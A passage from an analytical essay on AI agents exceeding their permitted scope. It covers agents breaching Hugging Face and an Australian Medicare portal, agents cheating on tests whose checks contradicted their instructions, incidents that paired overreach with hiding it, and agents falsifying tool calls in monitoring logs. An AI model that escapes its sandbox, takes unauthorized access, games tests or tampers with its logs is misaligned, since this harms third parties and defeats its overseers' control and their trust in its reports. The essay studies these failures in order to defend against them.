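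This case is in one respect more worrying for ordinary organisations than the Hugging Face case, because a company might well ask an agent to research medical spending, whereas the Hugging Face agents had instructions to hack something. But the agent in this case lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case does not show how a commercial product would behave.

Services Australia had never decided to connect an agent to anything, so it had no permission to revoke, and it did not know about the flaw in its portal. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that officials heard about the breaches almost three months after they happened. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, and it used an address meant for tips from the public.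 In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

### Impossible tasks and access that is too narrow

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed a great deal to the Hugging Face attack. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Bouke (2026) calculates in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved. The difference is very large, although the ratio measures discussion rather than break-ins, and agents probably spent longer on unsolved tasks, which gave them more time to find the board.

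Bouke reviewed 22 incidents in which agents caused, or tried to cause, effects outside their permitted scope, and found that six involved tasks that nobody could have completed within that scope. The true number could be higher, because the reports on another nine did not say whether the task could be completed within scope. The classification is also uncertain, because a second reading of the same reports agreed with the first on this question in only 55% of cases.

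This suggests a risk in the advice to keep permissions as narrow as possible. If an agent lacks a permission its task needs, it cannot complete the task within scope, and a persistent agent may look for another way. This danger is plausible but not well tested, because most of the explanations Bouke quotes concern broken tests, such as an expired target or a prompt that wrongly led the agent to believe there was no solution. The closest to a missing permission is an OpenAI training task that depended on linked material the agent could not reach.

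Bouke's model helps in estimating how large it might be:

Chance of overreach = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its scope, and *b* is the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. At the rates in Noyan's test, role ceilings would obstruct 200 of a company's 10,000 tasks a year, and the task classifier would obstruct 2,100. If the agent tried to work around 1% of these obstructions and one attempt in ten succeeded, there would be 0.2 cases of successful overreach a year with role ceilings and 2.1 with the classifier. Narrower access would still be worthwhile if it prevented more harm than the roughly two extra cases caused.

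Giving the agent a way to stop could remove most of this extra risk. Bouke cites an experiment with coding tasks whose tests contradicted their instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag the task for a person. If a similar option reduced workarounds in the same proportion, the 2.1 cases would fall to 0.35. Cheating on a test differs from breaking into a system, so the benefit could be larger or smaller.

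Agents also need a working way to abandon a task. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command failed because of a configuration mistake, and it tried to give up seven more times. A deployer who narrows an agent's access should therefore check that the agent can report a missing permission and that somebody will respond.

### Evidence that developers treat overreach as a property of the model

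As part of its response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says it is developing training tasks that teach models to stay within their original permissions even after they discover exposed credentials or meet persuasive agents. It also rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

OpenAI took the more expensive step of pausing reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI says this work had a significant cost and delayed its research.

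OpenAI decided to wait for evidence of alignment, as well as secure sandboxes, before resuming the run. This suggests that it did not think restricting access was enough and that it considers overreach partly a property of the model. But OpenAI also strengthened its sandboxes and restricted internet access, so its actions do not suggest that the model matters more than access. Concern for its reputation so soon after the Hugging Face attack may also have influenced the decision.

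METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. This is another reason to look at the model, because confusion about the limits might explain overreach but is a poor explanation for hiding it. The 25 cases don't show how often this happens, because METR selected the most interesting cases from its own tests and took 21 others from Anthropic's published reports on its models.

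Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) come closer to comparing models with similar access. AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports 19 actions outside the intended scope in 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Access alone cannot easily explain why one model took so many. However, the count does not give a failure rate for each model, because the actions were concentrated in ten runs and some prompts contained mistakes.

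### Are these also failures of integration?

People who think risk depends mainly on access can reply that each of these incidents also involved a bad integration decision or a weak boundary. OpenAI connected its sandboxes to a service with internet access and ran the tests without its usual monitoring. Someone had left working Hugging Face credentials where the public could see them. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She argues that describing this as an AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made it possible.

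Bouke's review gives this reply only weak support. The surroundings allowed an effect outside the permitted scope in 20 of the 22 incidents, but that is almost true by definition, since an agent can't affect a system unless something lets it. The other two incidents were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the sandbox. If every successful overreach counts as an integration failure, no incident could count against the claim that integration is the main cause. The opposite claim has the same defect, since every overreach could also be called a model failure on the grounds that a perfectly obedient model would have stopped.

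Testing this claim requires a stricter definition of integration failure. An overreach could count as one only if the organisation running the agent could have closed the route beforehand while still allowing the task, based on what it knew or could easily have found out.

| Where the agent got through | What let it through | Could the organisation running it have closed the route? |
|---|---|---|
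| PocketOS's database | A stray token | Yes, by keeping the token away from the agent |
| OpenAI's sandboxes, at first | Unknown flaws in the package service | Possibly, by supplying packages without an internet-connected service |
| OpenAI's sandboxes, after the July repairs | Further flaws in the same service | Yes, by isolating the service before restarting the tests |
| The Medicare statistics portal | A flaw in the agency's website | Probably not, without making the research harder |

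By this standard, the Hugging Face attack was a failure of integration as well as of the model. OpenAI may not have known about the flaws at first, but one of its teams had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, well before the company restarted the tests.

The Australian case is a better counterexample because it is hard to see which connection OpenAI should have refused. An agent that researches medical spending needs to read government websites, and a sensible list of approved sites would probably have included the portal. Services Australia could have prevented the breach by finding the flaw, and OpenAI could have done so by using a more restrained model or watching the agent more closely.

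Agents' behaviour also varied a great deal without any change in the permissions that OpenAI had granted. At Hugging Face, a minority of agents read the message board, wrote that the activity was unethical and declined to join. Among agents already active on the board before the attack, more than 90% took part, often after acknowledging that it was outside their task. Bouke reads OpenAI's figures as showing that almost no agents used the board at the three lowest settings for reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works through a problem, compared with about 7% at the highest setting.

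After the attack, OpenAI found that running agents with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. This was the largest reported difference, and it came from neither a new model nor narrower permissions. It suggests that a company's choices about what surrounds the model matter a great deal, even when they don't change what the model can access. However, OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, and a 100-fold reduction may not be enough at a large scale. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise misbehave, that reduction would still leave ten.

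### Does growing capability make access limits more valuable?

More capable models are better at finding flaws, so they can get through boundaries that would have stopped earlier models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. But more capable agents can also do more with any access they obtain, so unnecessary connections become more dangerous.

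The value of a limit depends on both how often the agent tests it and how often it holds. The table compares four hypothetical agents that face the same limit for a year.

| Invented agent | Attempts to get past the limit | Share that succeed | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 20 | 1% | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| More capable, equally inclined to try | 20 | 25% | 15 | 5 |
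| More capable and more persistent | 40 | 25% | 30 | 10 |
| More capable but better trained | 2 | 25% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The limit blocks more attempts by the more persistent agent than by the less capable one, but 50 times as many succeed, so it is more valuable but less sufficient. It blocks few attempts by the better-trained agent because that agent makes few. The effect of growing capability on the value of access limits therefore depends on whether developers can make models more restrained as they become more able. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, told Scientific American that developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this behaviour and still can't.

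Organisations should also consider how capable an agent is when choosing its limits. A complicated service that separates permitted requests from forbidden ones may contain an unnoticed flaw. Deleting a credential or removing a network connection leaves an agent much less to exploit. These simpler limits should remain more effective as models improve, although an agent may still find another route. Better models can also help defenders, and OpenAI now uses its own models to test its isolation continuously.

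Running many agents makes even a rare failure likely. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out, the chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents gets out is about 86%. The Hugging Face agents shared what they found, so they were not independent. After one discovered a route, others could use it.

Organisations therefore also need to notice when a boundary fails. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the recent incidents began differently: OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta accidentally connected tests to the internet, and AISI did so deliberately. Martin sees a lack of monitoring as their shared failure. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

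Agents may tamper with the records used to monitor them. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they identified were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. This finding strongly supports keeping logs where agents cannot alter them, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend.

Few companies run thousands of agents on hacking tasks with safety filters off, and only one of Bouke's 22 incidents happened in ordinary deployment. For most deployers, deleting stray credentials is probably more urgent than preparing for an agent that discovers unknown flaws. That may not be true for long, since OpenAI expects many other models, including freely available ones, to reach similar hacking ability soon.
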